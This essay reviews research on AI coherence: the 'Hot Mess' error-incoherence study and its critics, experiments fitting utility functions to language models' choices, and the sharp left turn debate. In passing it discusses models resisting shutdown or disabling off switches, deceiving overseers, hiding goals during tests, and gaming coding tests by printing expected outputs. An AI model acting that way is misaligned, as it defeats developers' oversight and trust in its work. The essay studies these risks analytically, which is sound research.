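In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein restated his theory in terms that researchers could measure without asking for opinions. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, carried out the measurements through a fellowship program at Anthropic. They gave a model the same problem many times. Its bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and its variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Then

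error = bias² + variance,

error-incoherence = variance / error.

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value of 1 means its answers are right on average but scattered.

The ratio describes what a model's errors consist of, and it can rise while every kind of error falls:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
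| Second model | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.75 |

The second model has a tenth of the first model's error and lower variance, but its error-incoherence is three times as high.

The LessWrong user RobertM made this his central complaint in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). He imagined a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth, and asked whether its huge error-incoherence was supposed to reassure him that it would not pursue goals contrary to his interests. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position to be in, because any wrong goal the model pursued would probably change from one run to the next. That is a fair point about the kind of failure to expect, but the ratio doesn't measure how often the model fails or how much harm it could do, so it isn't a measure of either capability or danger.

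Applying the formula to a single pass-or-fail test raises another difficulty. Suppose a model writes a program 30 times and 24 of the programs pass the test. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the average result is 0.8. The squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8. If only 6 programs pass, the error-incoherence is 0.2. Error-incoherence on one test equals the pass rate, so a model that improves on the test scores as more "incoherent" because of the formula itself. Over a set of tests, the ratio can still fall if the remaining failures are mostly on tests that the model never passes.

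### Longer runs and more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025, on models that were then at the frontier. These included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The main tasks were these:

| Task | Error is the distance from | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU, multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge | The correct answer | 30 per question |
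| SWE-bench Verified, 500 programming problems | Passing every test of the code | 30 per problem |
| Questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected | The answer labeled as aligned | 30 per question |
| A small optimization problem | The lowest point of a function | 4,096 starting points |

In all four settings, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. The safety questions gave noisier results than the others, and Hägele and colleagues did not plot the question sets that showed no noticeable trend.

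Some critics thought the finding obvious, because harder tasks take longer and cause more mistakes, and there is no reason for a model's wrong goals, if it has any, to become more common at the same rate. Hägele and colleagues tried to separate length from difficulty by splitting the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more scattered. They found much the same on SWE-bench when they divided the attempts by number of actions. The arithmetic of pass rates can't explain this, since accuracy hardly changed.

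The comparison still doesn't show that the model causes the pattern. On some questions, perhaps only one answer has a short argument that sounds plausible, while three have long ones. Anyone who thought at length about such a question would reach more varied answers, so the pattern could come from the questions.

In another experiment, the researchers used the models' settings to allow more reasoning, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This is evidence against the idea that long reasoning in itself makes answers less consistent. The researchers suggest that a larger allowance gives a model more chance to correct itself. When a model reasons at length without a raised allowance, it may instead have become lost.

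Averaging a model's answers also reduces their scatter. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size and the bias stayed the same, as statistical theory predicts. If we averaged ten answers from the first model in the table of ratios, its variance would fall from 0.10 to 0.01 and its error-incoherence from 0.25 to about 0.03. Averaging suits exam questions better than actions, because an agent can't average away something it has already done, such as deleting a database. But a developer could have the agent compare ten plans before it acts, so the model's scattered errors need not carry over to the finished product.

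*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) suggests a test for what goes wrong in long runs. An agent may lose track of something it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or know everything relevant and choose badly. To tell these apart, researchers could repeat the crucial information just before the decision, then let the agent ask for more, and see which failures remain. Only those failures would be evidence about the agent's values. The post predicts that forgetting accounts for most of the scatter in long runs, but nobody has reported running the test.

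### Larger models

The hot mess theory is about intelligence, so comparing small and large models tests it more directly. Hägele and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to Qwen3 models of different sizes and grouped the questions by how long the 32-billion-weight version reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence was also lower on questions that needed little reasoning. In the group that needed the most reasoning, error-incoherence was higher for larger models because squared bias fell faster with size than variance did.

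Hägele and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other families of open models, Google's Gemma3 and Meta's Llama3. On the hardest group of MMLU questions, error-incoherence again rose with model size for Gemma3, but not for Llama3. RobertM pointed out that Gemma3's error-incoherence fell as the models grew in four of the five groups and rose only slightly in the fifth. He thought the upward slopes for Qwen3 looked like noise. Hägele and colleagues also found that, for Qwen3 on GPQA and MMLU, reasoning length affected error-incoherence much more than model size did.

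Errors in the answer key could produce part of the fall in randomness on easy questions, because the calculation assumes that every official answer is right. A strong model that always gives the true answer to a mislabeled question is counted as making the same mistake every time. Such questions would make up more of the model's measured error as its real mistakes disappeared.

Sohl-Dickstein answered that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments. Error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three settings, but one was his 2023 survey, which measured opinions, and the other was the small optimization problem. In the third setting, actual language models, the results were mixed, with most of the trends flat or falling. Those results are enough to reject the claim that larger models always make more consistent errors, but they don't establish that larger models make less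 consistent ones.

### Imitating an optimizer

The optimization problem was a controlled test of whether a network first learns the right objective or the ability to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues wrote a program that moves downhill in steps of fixed length toward the lowest point of a four-dimensional function shaped like a long, narrow bowl. They recorded 20,000 of the program's paths, each 4,096 steps long, and trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million weights, to predict the next step from the current position. Each network then had to find its own way down for 2,048 steps, adding each predicted step to its current position.

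The networks always chose their most probable output, so variance here means differences between starting points, not between repeated runs. Error-incoherence rose as the paths got longer. The smallest networks stalled, which limited how far their paths could scatter, while larger ones followed the program's path for longer. Increasing network size reduced bias much more than variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that networks learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

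RobertM objected that a small network misses the lowest point because it lacks the ability to reach it, not because it has a different target. He thought the experiment provided almost no evidence about superintelligent systems. A commenter on his post replied that the faster fall in bias is at least some evidence that networks acquire the right target before they become effective optimizers, and that the strength of this evidence is an open question. Sohl-Dickstein defended the extrapolation on the general grounds that regularities in small systems have often held in much larger ones, and he trusts such regularities more than thought experiments.

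The experiment seems weakest as a test of whether networks learn the wrong goal, because every path in the training data led to the lowest point of the same function. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze, the agent could earn full reward by looking for red things instead of doors, but no comparable alternative would have fitted these networks' training data equally well. We should therefore expect them to learn the right goal early.

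### The argument from dynamical systems

Hägele and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect scattered failures. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes step by step according to a rule. A language model writing text is a dynamical system because each word it adds changes what it will write next. Systems that optimize a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, which means roughly that a system picked at random would have no chance of being an optimizer. The researchers concluded that AIs will not act as optimizers without considerable effort.

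RobertM quoted and endorsed a reply by Claude Opus 4.5. According to the reply, systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet developers have built both, because training doesn't pick systems at random. Sohl-Dickstein agreed with all of this and said it was his point, because nearly every interesting property of a dynamical system takes hard work to produce.

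Sohl-Dickstein's answer keeps the argument from being absurd but leaves it weak, because AI companies are working hard on systems that reach difficult goals over long periods, just as they worked on fluent text, and nothing in the argument shows that they are less likely to succeed this time. He also replies that companies try to reduce the total number of errors but don't deliberately influence how the remaining ones divide between bias and variance. This is a better argument, though it supports uncertainty about the division more than a prediction of variance.

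### What the authors changed

One of the researchers replied to RobertM in the comments and accepted part of the criticism, writing that "coherence" had been a confusing name and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The study had not measured how many errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single run are related. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the accompanying blog post and called parts of it sloppy, but he still thought RobertM was wrong about the paper itself.

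The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues calls the relationship with model intelligence "inconsistent" and describes the effect of length as the most robust finding. It also says that the method needs a well-defined right answer, so it can't reveal much about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. The researchers kept their main conclusion in both versions, that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained the model to pursue. They softened the blog's claim only slightly, from "evidence" to "a piece of evidence".

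### How much of this reaches the premise

Error-incoherence does not measure whether preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. A bookkeeper with perfectly ordered preferences has high error-incoherence if she makes random slips in her sums. A model that always prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples has circular preferences, yet its answers have no variance. The result is also compatible with models succeeding at longer and longer tasks, because it describes only their errors.

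The study bears more directly on the fear that a network will become very good at getting results before it acquires the right aim. The commenter who defended the optimization experiment argued that such a network should fail consistently. In one well-known case, an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead, and did so competently wherever the coin was. If the failures of capable models are mostly inconsistent, that is some evidence against this picture. But a model that gets a chemistry question wrong has usually failed to work out the answer, which reveals little about what it would aim for if it had the power to choose.

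RobertM also complained that the paper assumes away models that deliberately hide their goals. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a deceptive model fits the framework easily, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted and would therefore have high bias. That follows from the definition of bias, but researchers would not measure high bias in a model that behaved well whenever they tested it. They would see only its occasional unintended mistakes, which would make it look erratic and harmless.

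Hägele and colleagues themselves describe a case in which greater capability should make errors more consistent. They divide bias into two parts: the gap between what the model does and what its training rewards, and the gap between what the training rewards and what the developers wanted. Suppose developers reward a programming agent for passing tests, and the easiest way to pass is to write code that recognizes the tests and prints the expected results. A weak agent will manage this only sometimes, but a strong one could do it every time. As variance and the first kind of bias shrink, the second kind makes up most of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues therefore recommend more work on badly specified rewards. Their results don't rule out a coherent agent with a goal learned from such rewards.

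Inconsistent behavior may do little to prevent a model from resisting shutdown. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 one of the questions about being disconnected, its choice between the two answers changed on almost every attempt, though they picked this example because it was among the most variable. If an agent disabled its off switch in 30 percent of runs, for no consistent reason, the chance that it would leave the switch alone in all of ten independent runs would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent.

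## Utility functions fitted to language models' choices, from 2025

Since 2025, several groups of researchers have tested language models' preferences by giving a model pairs of options, recording its choices, and checking whether a single utility function fits them. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that one does, and that the fit is better for more capable models, as defenders of the coherence premise would expect. In 2026 other researchers got more mixed results when they varied the options, had models carry out the tasks they chose, and offered models their preferred outcomes as rewards.

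### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues compiled 500 short descriptions of events, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They showed a model two at a time and asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times. Since 500 events make 124,750 pairs, they asked about a sample and concentrated on pairs where the preference looked close.

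They then fitted a random-utility model, which treats an outcome's utility as a number that varies from one choice to the next. If outcome x has an average utility of μ(x) and a spread of σ(x), the chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With averages of 1.0 and 0.4 and spreads of 0.6 and 0.8, z is 0.6, and the model should pick x about 73 percent of the time.

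If a model's choices were unrelated to one another, utilities fitted to some of them would not predict the rest. Across 23 models, the fitted utilities matched test choices more accurately as the models became larger and more capable. Cycles also became rarer, falling below 1 percent of cases for the largest models. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in 25 percent of cases, because two of the eight possible patterns among three outcomes are cycles.

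Some of this order probably comes from which outcomes were on the list. Almost anyone would rank the asteroid below the kayak, and three outcomes that are far apart in value rarely form a cycle. But GPT-4o's utilities also stayed much the same under changes that should not matter, such as asking in seven different languages or asking after a long passage of software engineering work. Changing the role a model played had a larger effect. One model's utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13.

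The axioms also cover gambles, so Mazeika and colleagues compared the fitted utility of a lottery with the average utility of its prizes. If a model's utility is 1 for $100 and −1 for nothing, an even chance of each should have a utility of 0. The gap between the fitted utility and the average shrank as models became more capable. It also shrank for events with no stated odds, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, whose utility should be an average over the possible candidates. These results support the claim that larger models approximately maximize expected utility. They don't show that the models satisfy the independence axiom, because a slight extra preference for certainty is enough to produce the Allais choices but would barely affect the average gap.

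One of their findings doesn't fit the idealized agent. When offered $1,000 now or a larger sum later, more capable models discounted the future more nearly as humans do, along a hyperbolic curve. Someone with such a curve might prefer $1,000 today to $1,100 next month, but $1,100 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve. If she applies the same curve a year later, she will change her mind, so a dealer could charge her a cent now to switch to the later payment and another cent then to switch back. The four axioms don't rule this out because they concern preferences at a single moment.

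Mazeika and colleagues also looked for signs that the rankings affect decisions. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. They also described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models assigned lower utility to these futures when the reversal was more drastic. If this pattern carried over to behavior, it would matter for efforts to correct models. Mazeika and colleagues say these results do not indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values.

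### Indifference, or a habit of picking the first option

When two outcomes are nearly tied, some models answer with the same letter whichever outcome is listed first. GPT-4o tends to answer "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues average the results from the two orders, which turns such answers into an even split, and they interpret this as indifference. In support, they show that averaging makes the utility function fit much better across many models.

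That evidence is weaker than they suggest, because averaging removes a constant bias whatever its cause. It would also improve the fit if the models just tended to pick the option in one position.

Whether a dealer could exploit the model depends on which explanation is right. Suppose a model that owns a kayak always picks the first option when it compares a kayak with a canoe. If it is indifferent between them, it should refuse to pay a dollar to swap, wherever the swap appears in the list. If it picks the first option regardless of the fee, the dealer can list the swap first, collect a dollar, and then charge another dollar to swap back in the same way. An agent with a preference gap might also accept both swaps, since a dollar need not settle the comparison.

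Forced choices without a fee can't distinguish indifference from incomparability, which makes completeness hard to test. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, and find that larger models are more decisive. But an agent that is indifferent between the options in half the pairs could still have complete preferences.

### Making one option better

A utility function fitted to a fixed list of options might not extend to new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested this in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) by changing the outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it prefers B instead, its preferences form a cycle, because it also prefers the improved A to A.

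Ajayi and colleagues started from outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' list. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each one into a ladder by writing three weaker and three stronger versions that varied one feature. A ladder about freedom of worship, for example, might run from a ban on private prayer to full protection for public ceremonies. People checked the ladders and had 35 revised. A second model, GPT-5.5, then judged whether each step was an improvement, and the researchers kept the 100 ladders that passed every check.

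They compared all seven versions with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, making 20 choices for each pair, ten in each order. This gives 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model picked the ladder's outcome as it improved from the first step to the seventh. A curve passes if it never falls. These are the percentages that passed for six of the models:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
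|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning before answering helped most models, though it lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's score. Size did not consistently help. GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0 without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not come from capability. They suggest that training small models on the outputs of larger ones may make the small ones more consistent, but they did not test this.

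With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 picked the better of two versions from the same ladder 99.4 percent of the time when it compared them directly. Its answers went wrong when it compared each version with something else, so the models' failures did not come from misunderstanding the ladders. Failure rates also varied by subject. With reasoning on, 89 percent of curves about life and species passed on average, compared with 39 percent of those about personal freedom.

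The pass rate is strict in one way and lenient in another. Seven different win rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 times, so even a pass rate of 58.6 percent reflects a great deal of order. A curve fails if the win rate drops from 19 choices out of 20 to 18, although the model still clearly prefers the same option and there is no cycle. But a curve passes if it stays at 20 out of 20 throughout, and it would also pass if it stayed at 10 out of 20, as it might for a model with a preference gap. Opus 4.6 with reasoning on had the highest pass rate, but only 58 percent of its curves showed a reliable trend, the lowest share of any model tested. Some of its success may come from one-sided comparisons in which the versions made no difference, and Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders.

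These results correct Mazeika and colleagues' account but don't refute it. In Ajayi and colleagues' data, an outcome's position on its ladder usually helped to predict choices left out of the fit. So the models respond to improvements, but not reliably enough for one ranking to predict every new comparison.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Receiving a kayak means little to a language model, and nothing happened when a model chose one. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the one they chose. One experiment used 200 questions, most of them from Quora, and another used 180 work assignments from GDPval, a collection that covers nine sectors of the economy. To save money, the researchers cut off the work assignments after 300 tokens, but the models did not know this when they chose.

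On the questions, models that scored higher on an index of intelligence tended to have lower rates of cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Preferences also grew stronger with capability in both experiments.

Part of the trend in cycles came from some models' tendency to favor an option because of its position. Wang and colleagues randomized the order of the options and counted cycles in the raw choices, without averaging over both orders. A model that always picked the first option would therefore choose between tasks at random, and about a quarter of its triples would be cycles. After the researchers removed the models with a strong position bias, the correlation on questions weakened to −0.60. It was still statistically significant, but the rank correlation was not. On work assignments the trend had looked similar, but with the same filter the correlation was only −0.25, which could easily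 be chance (p = 0.42). With 13 models left, the test could also have missed a real but modest trend.

Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because they consider cycles incoherent whether they come from position bias or from confused values. They are right if the aim is to predict losses, since a dealer can exploit either kind of cycle. But the cause matters for predicting what a system will try to achieve, because a weak habit of saying "A" could disappear as models improve without the models acquiring new or more unified goals.

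The study also found preferences that developers probably did not intend. Models were more willing to take the longer version of a task when it was creative than when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and this difference was larger in more capable models. They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Nearly every model's favorite questions were ones designed to elicit the abstract, reflective writing that models produce when they can write about anything. The researchers could not tell when these preferences arose because they had no versions of the models from before assistant training.

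### A preferred outcome as a reward

A model might rank outcomes consistently without trying to bring about those it ranks higher. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Whether this ranking is dangerous depends on whether it affects anything besides the model's answers to questions about which outcome it prefers.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, using outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fit. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome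 came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models, which were not told about the reward, judged which of the two entries was better.

The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. When the prompt urged the model to make a strong effort, its entry won 76.8 percent of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the judges could recognize better work.

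In the test of effort, both prompts promised money for a children's hospital, yet the models wrote better entries when told to try hard, so they had not been doing their best for the hospital without that instruction. This weakens the objection that a maximizer would do its best for the lower-ranked reward as well as the higher-ranked one, since saving lives is good in any country and effort may have no downside for a model.

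The models may also not have believed in the sponsor. But the promised outcome did have some effect, since entries written when a win would fund something harmful beat entries written with no sponsor only 40.5 percent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that training had probably taught models to oppose, so this looks more like a learned aversion than a general ranking at work. Their result is good evidence against treating a fitted utility function as a list of the model's goals. However, it covers only writing quality, and an agent that doesn't write a better essay for a preferred outcome might still choose that outcome when it has the power to.

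### Portfolios, rents and social dilemmas

Economists have found the most orderly choices in narrower settings. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose among investments described by expected return and risk. The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive, and they rejected investments that were worse in both respects. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees.

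The models did worse on conditions about how the menu is presented. Moving an investment to a different position, or adding a third investment that nobody should want, could change the value a model gave it. If a model picks A three times as often as B, adding an option that is worse than B in both respects should leave that ratio unchanged, but for these models it sometimes shifted. Buchanan and Foster found that such changes mostly affected the strength of a preference and not its direction, so the effects show up in actual choices only when two options are nearly tied.

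Near-perfect transitivity is easier to achieve with these investments than on a ladder about religious freedom. Two numbers describe each investment completely, and a model that scores investments by applying any fixed formula to those numbers will never produce a cycle. The options in Mazeika and colleagues' list have no common units, so a model has to find some way to compare them.

Models show more inconsistency when asked for amounts of money than when asked to choose between options. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a user and asked what that user would pay for various flights, hotels and apartments. If the answers are $2,000 for one apartment and $1,700 for another, the user should be willing to pay $300 more for the first. They asked for this difference separately and found large, persistent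 disagreements with the individual prices. They averaged over repeated answers, so random variation does not explain the result. Because the models were judging on someone else's behalf, the result bears more on their reliability as advisers than on their own preferences.

Preferences measured in one setting may also fail to predict behavior in another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated how much models cared about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment, using 15 standard questionnaires and tasks and three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. The questionnaire results did not consistently predict play in the games. But estimates from one game helped predict play in the others, which suggests the models have some stable tendencies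 that the questionnaires miss. The estimation had to allow for short planning horizons, repeated moves and occasional lapses, so the players it describes are not perfect maximizers.

### Which axioms, and whether anyone traded

Several of these studies use names from expected utility theory for conditions that differ from the theory's own. Buchanan and Foster count a model as complete if it answers with one of the options on the menu, and as continuous if its choices change smoothly as returns and risks change. Their condition about unwanted third options also differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries.

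| Study | What the models chose | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Described outcomes and lotteries | Transitivity, decisiveness, and whether a lottery's utility equals its expected utility |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Improved and worsened versions of outcomes | Whether an improvement ever makes an option less popular |
| Wang and colleagues | Tasks they then performed | Transitivity |
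| Zhou and Ackerman | Outcomes, later used as rewards | Transitivity, and whether utilities affect the quality of work |
| Buchanan and Foster | One investment from a menu | Transitivity, a preference for better investments, and insensitivity to the menu |
| Ford and colleagues | Dollar amounts for a described user | Whether one utility function in dollars fits all the answers |
| Abels and colleagues | Moves in games, and answers to questionnaires | Whether preferences from one setting predict choices in another |

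The seven studies focus mostly on transitivity, and none tries to extract money through a series of trades. Two other studies come closer to the classical arguments. The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) tested models against all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found widespread violations, though models that reasoned at greater length did substantially better. He also reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) constructed Dutch books and money pumps from models' inconsistent probabilities and preferences. This shows that someone who looks for trades that would lose a model money can find them. It doesn't show whether the model would accept those trades after learning the whole series in advance, as Gustafsson's fair test requires.

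An exploiter also deals with single runs, whereas a fitted utility function usually describes averages. Suppose a model picks x over y in 60 percent of runs, y over z in 60 percent, and x over z in 70 percent. The averages give a perfectly orderly ranking of x, then y, then z. But if the three choices are independent, the chance that they form a cycle on any one occasion is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.22.

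So a utility function can fit a model's average choices well even when its individual choices often form cycles among options that are close in value. A developer could remove these cycles by having the model choose several times and using the majority choice, though this takes more computation.

### Training on the axioms

Andrews proposes that developers measure violations of the axioms and penalize them during training. The representation theorems would let developers do this without deciding which outcomes the model should prefer. The classical theorems concern an agent's preferences over every conceivable option, so he relies on later versions that apply to a finite set of choices.

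His first penalty, for inconsistent probabilities, equals the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee per dollar staked. The man who put both rain and dry weather at 60 percent lost 20 cents on two one-dollar tickets, so his penalty would be 0.1.

The second penalty is for inconsistent purchases. The shopper in the earlier example twice spent $5 on a basket when the other one would have cost her $4. Each purchase implies that she prefers the basket she bought, so the two contradict each other. The contradiction disappears if we count a basket as rejected only when it cost less than a certain share of what she spent. In her case that share has to fall to 80 percent, and her penalty is the remaining 0.2. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 had an average penalty below 0.003, less than people had in comparable experiments. But each choice involved only two goods, and choices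 among more goods would leave more room for mistakes.

A third penalty, for investments under uncertainty, depends on whether a single set of probabilities and a single utility function can together explain all the model's choices.

Developers could generate millions of such problems and calculate the penalty from the model's answers alone. Andrews recommends giving the model a single role in each batch of problems, since it isn't clear that a weather forecaster and a stockbroker should agree, so the training would aim at local coherence. Different wordings of a problem would count as the same problem, so the penalty would discourage the sensitivity to presentation that Buchanan and Foster found.

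Andrews has not trained a model this way, but related methods have worked. He cites several studies in which training made models' probabilities more consistent. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices closely matched it. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73.2 to 90.6 percent.

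If developers adopted the proposal, they would be training models to be coherent, so a model's coherence would not support the claim that capable systems become coherent by default. The training could still help test that claim by showing whether consistency learned in one kind of task carries over to others.

Andrews stresses that a coherent model could still have terrible aims. He also notes that full expected utility theory may be too strict, because it forbids the dislike of unknown odds that Ellsberg described, a dislike that could be desirable in a cautious system. An agent that chooses arbitrarily between options it cannot compare will also sometimes violate these conditions, so the penalty could train away the preference gaps that Thornley's shutdown proposal depends on.

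## Long tasks, and whether coherence arrives gradually or suddenly

Researchers can test only existing models, but the coherence premise is about more capable ones. Measurements of today's models can give some warning if coherence grows a little with each generation, but they may reveal almost nothing about those more capable models if it arrives all at once.

### The sharp left turn

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), imagines a company whose AI systems pursue goals described in English across many video games. The developers train the systems to let certain characters remove them from a game, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, and to give good answers to moral questions. All of this works, and the developers decide that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes able to master fields far from its training, such as bioengineering. Its skills carry over to the new fields,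 but its willingness to be removed does not. It starts to avoid shutdown and to deceive people when that is useful. Soares calls this change the sharp left turn.

He expects it because he thinks good reasoning has a simple underlying structure, like arithmetic. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, so a system that has learned some of them tends to learn the rest. Nothing comparable moves its aims toward the ones its developers prefer. Whatever those aims are, it will usually achieve more of them by staying switched on, so better reasoning works against its training to accept shutdown.

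Soares does not assume that the system rewrites itself. Humans have never been able to redesign their own brains, yet they have built machines that fly much faster and higher than animals can and carry far more. He also thinks a system could do impressive things without getting close to ideal reasoning, since humans have.

Self-repair of the kind Omohundro described could also make coherence rise suddenly. A system that resolved one conflict between its preferences might apply the same solution to conflicts it had never met, so its coherence could stay low for years and then rise within days once it gained this ability. But noticing a conflict is not enough to remove it. Many people have known for years that they buy clothes they never wear, and they still buy them.

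A commenter on Soares's post asked why an AI should acquire the coherent pursuit of goals by the time it is superhuman at scientific reasoning, even if the two share a deep structure. By analogy, someone before the industrial revolution could have argued that matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, so people who learned to harness huge amounts of energy would soon be creating huge amounts of matter. They would have been right about the equivalence, but making even a human-sized pile of matter takes far more energy than humans can generate. This seems to be the main gap in Soares's argument. Soares gives a reason to expect the two abilities to come together eventually, but doesn't estimate how far apart they might arrive.

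### Values that merge step by step

Ngo proposed a slower mechanism in *Value systematization*. An agent systematizes its values when it starts treating them as special cases of a simpler and broader value. His clearest human example is utilitarians, who start with roughly the same moral intuitions as everyone else but end up caring mainly about total welfare, a value that accounts for many of those intuitions and overrides some of them.

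He expects an AI to begin with values close to whatever earned high reward in training. For example, it might value emotional connections with its users and appearing trustworthy, and both could become special cases of a broader goal of gaining influence over people. Systematization can also turn out well, as when respect for human morality and cooperation with other AIs merge into benevolence.

How far this goes depends on simplicity and on what Ngo calls conservatism, the preservation of existing values. Gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, and it also favors conservatism because it changes a network only a little at each step. Ngo expects early general AI systems to be more conservative than humans, because saving space matters less in a large network.

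Values can also become narrower. An AI that values acquiring resources may end up valuing only money if developers train it in settings where money is the only resource. Ngo thinks this narrowing could work against hidden goals. If an AI behaves well only as a means to a distant aim that hardly ever affects its actions, valuing good behavior directly might be simpler, and continued training might discard the aim.

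On this account, an AI that was at first honest because it valued honesty might later be honest because honesty brought it influence. Ngo calls the shift toward deception "a fairly continuous process". But the AI's behavior might not change until it was in an unfamiliar situation, much as a politician may think seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. Ngo also compares systematization to grokking, in which a network's performance on new examples improves dramatically long after its training score has stopped improving. So even if values merge gradually, outside observers may see no change for a long time before a large, sudden one.

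### Evolution and culture

Soares's main example of a sudden change is the human species. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that humans leapt ahead by partly overcoming a limit that AI developers don't face. In his account, everything animals learn is lost when they die, and only small genetic changes pass to the next generation. Culture let humans pass on some of what they learned as well.

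By his rough calculation, a brain that updates itself twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn is passed on, culture still accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. AI developers have no similar untapped source of learning, because they already put most of their computing power into learning, usually in one large training run.

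Pope also rejects the comparison of ancient humans to an AI in training and modern humans to the same AI in use. People today learned from birth in a modern environment, so they are new training runs rather than old systems placed in new conditions. He thinks their indifference to spreading their genes is weak evidence of how a trained AI would behave in unfamiliar situations.

*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* disputes Pope's account of evolutionary history and calls part of his post misleading. But his argument about training doesn't depend on the exact history. If developers already use the resource that culture released, they shouldn't expect to release it again.

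Pope accepts that AI progress could still speed up sharply, either because AI systems do AI research or because they seek out their own training data. He thinks developers could experiment with both processes in advance, and he expects alignment methods to keep working. He lists eight such methods and eleven recent technical advances, such as better ways to divide computing power between model size and data. He predicts that none of the advances will seriously interfere with any of the methods. He is probably right about these advances, most of which make training more efficient or more stable. But none of them gives a system a new ability to examine its own aims, so they don't test the case Soares is worried about.

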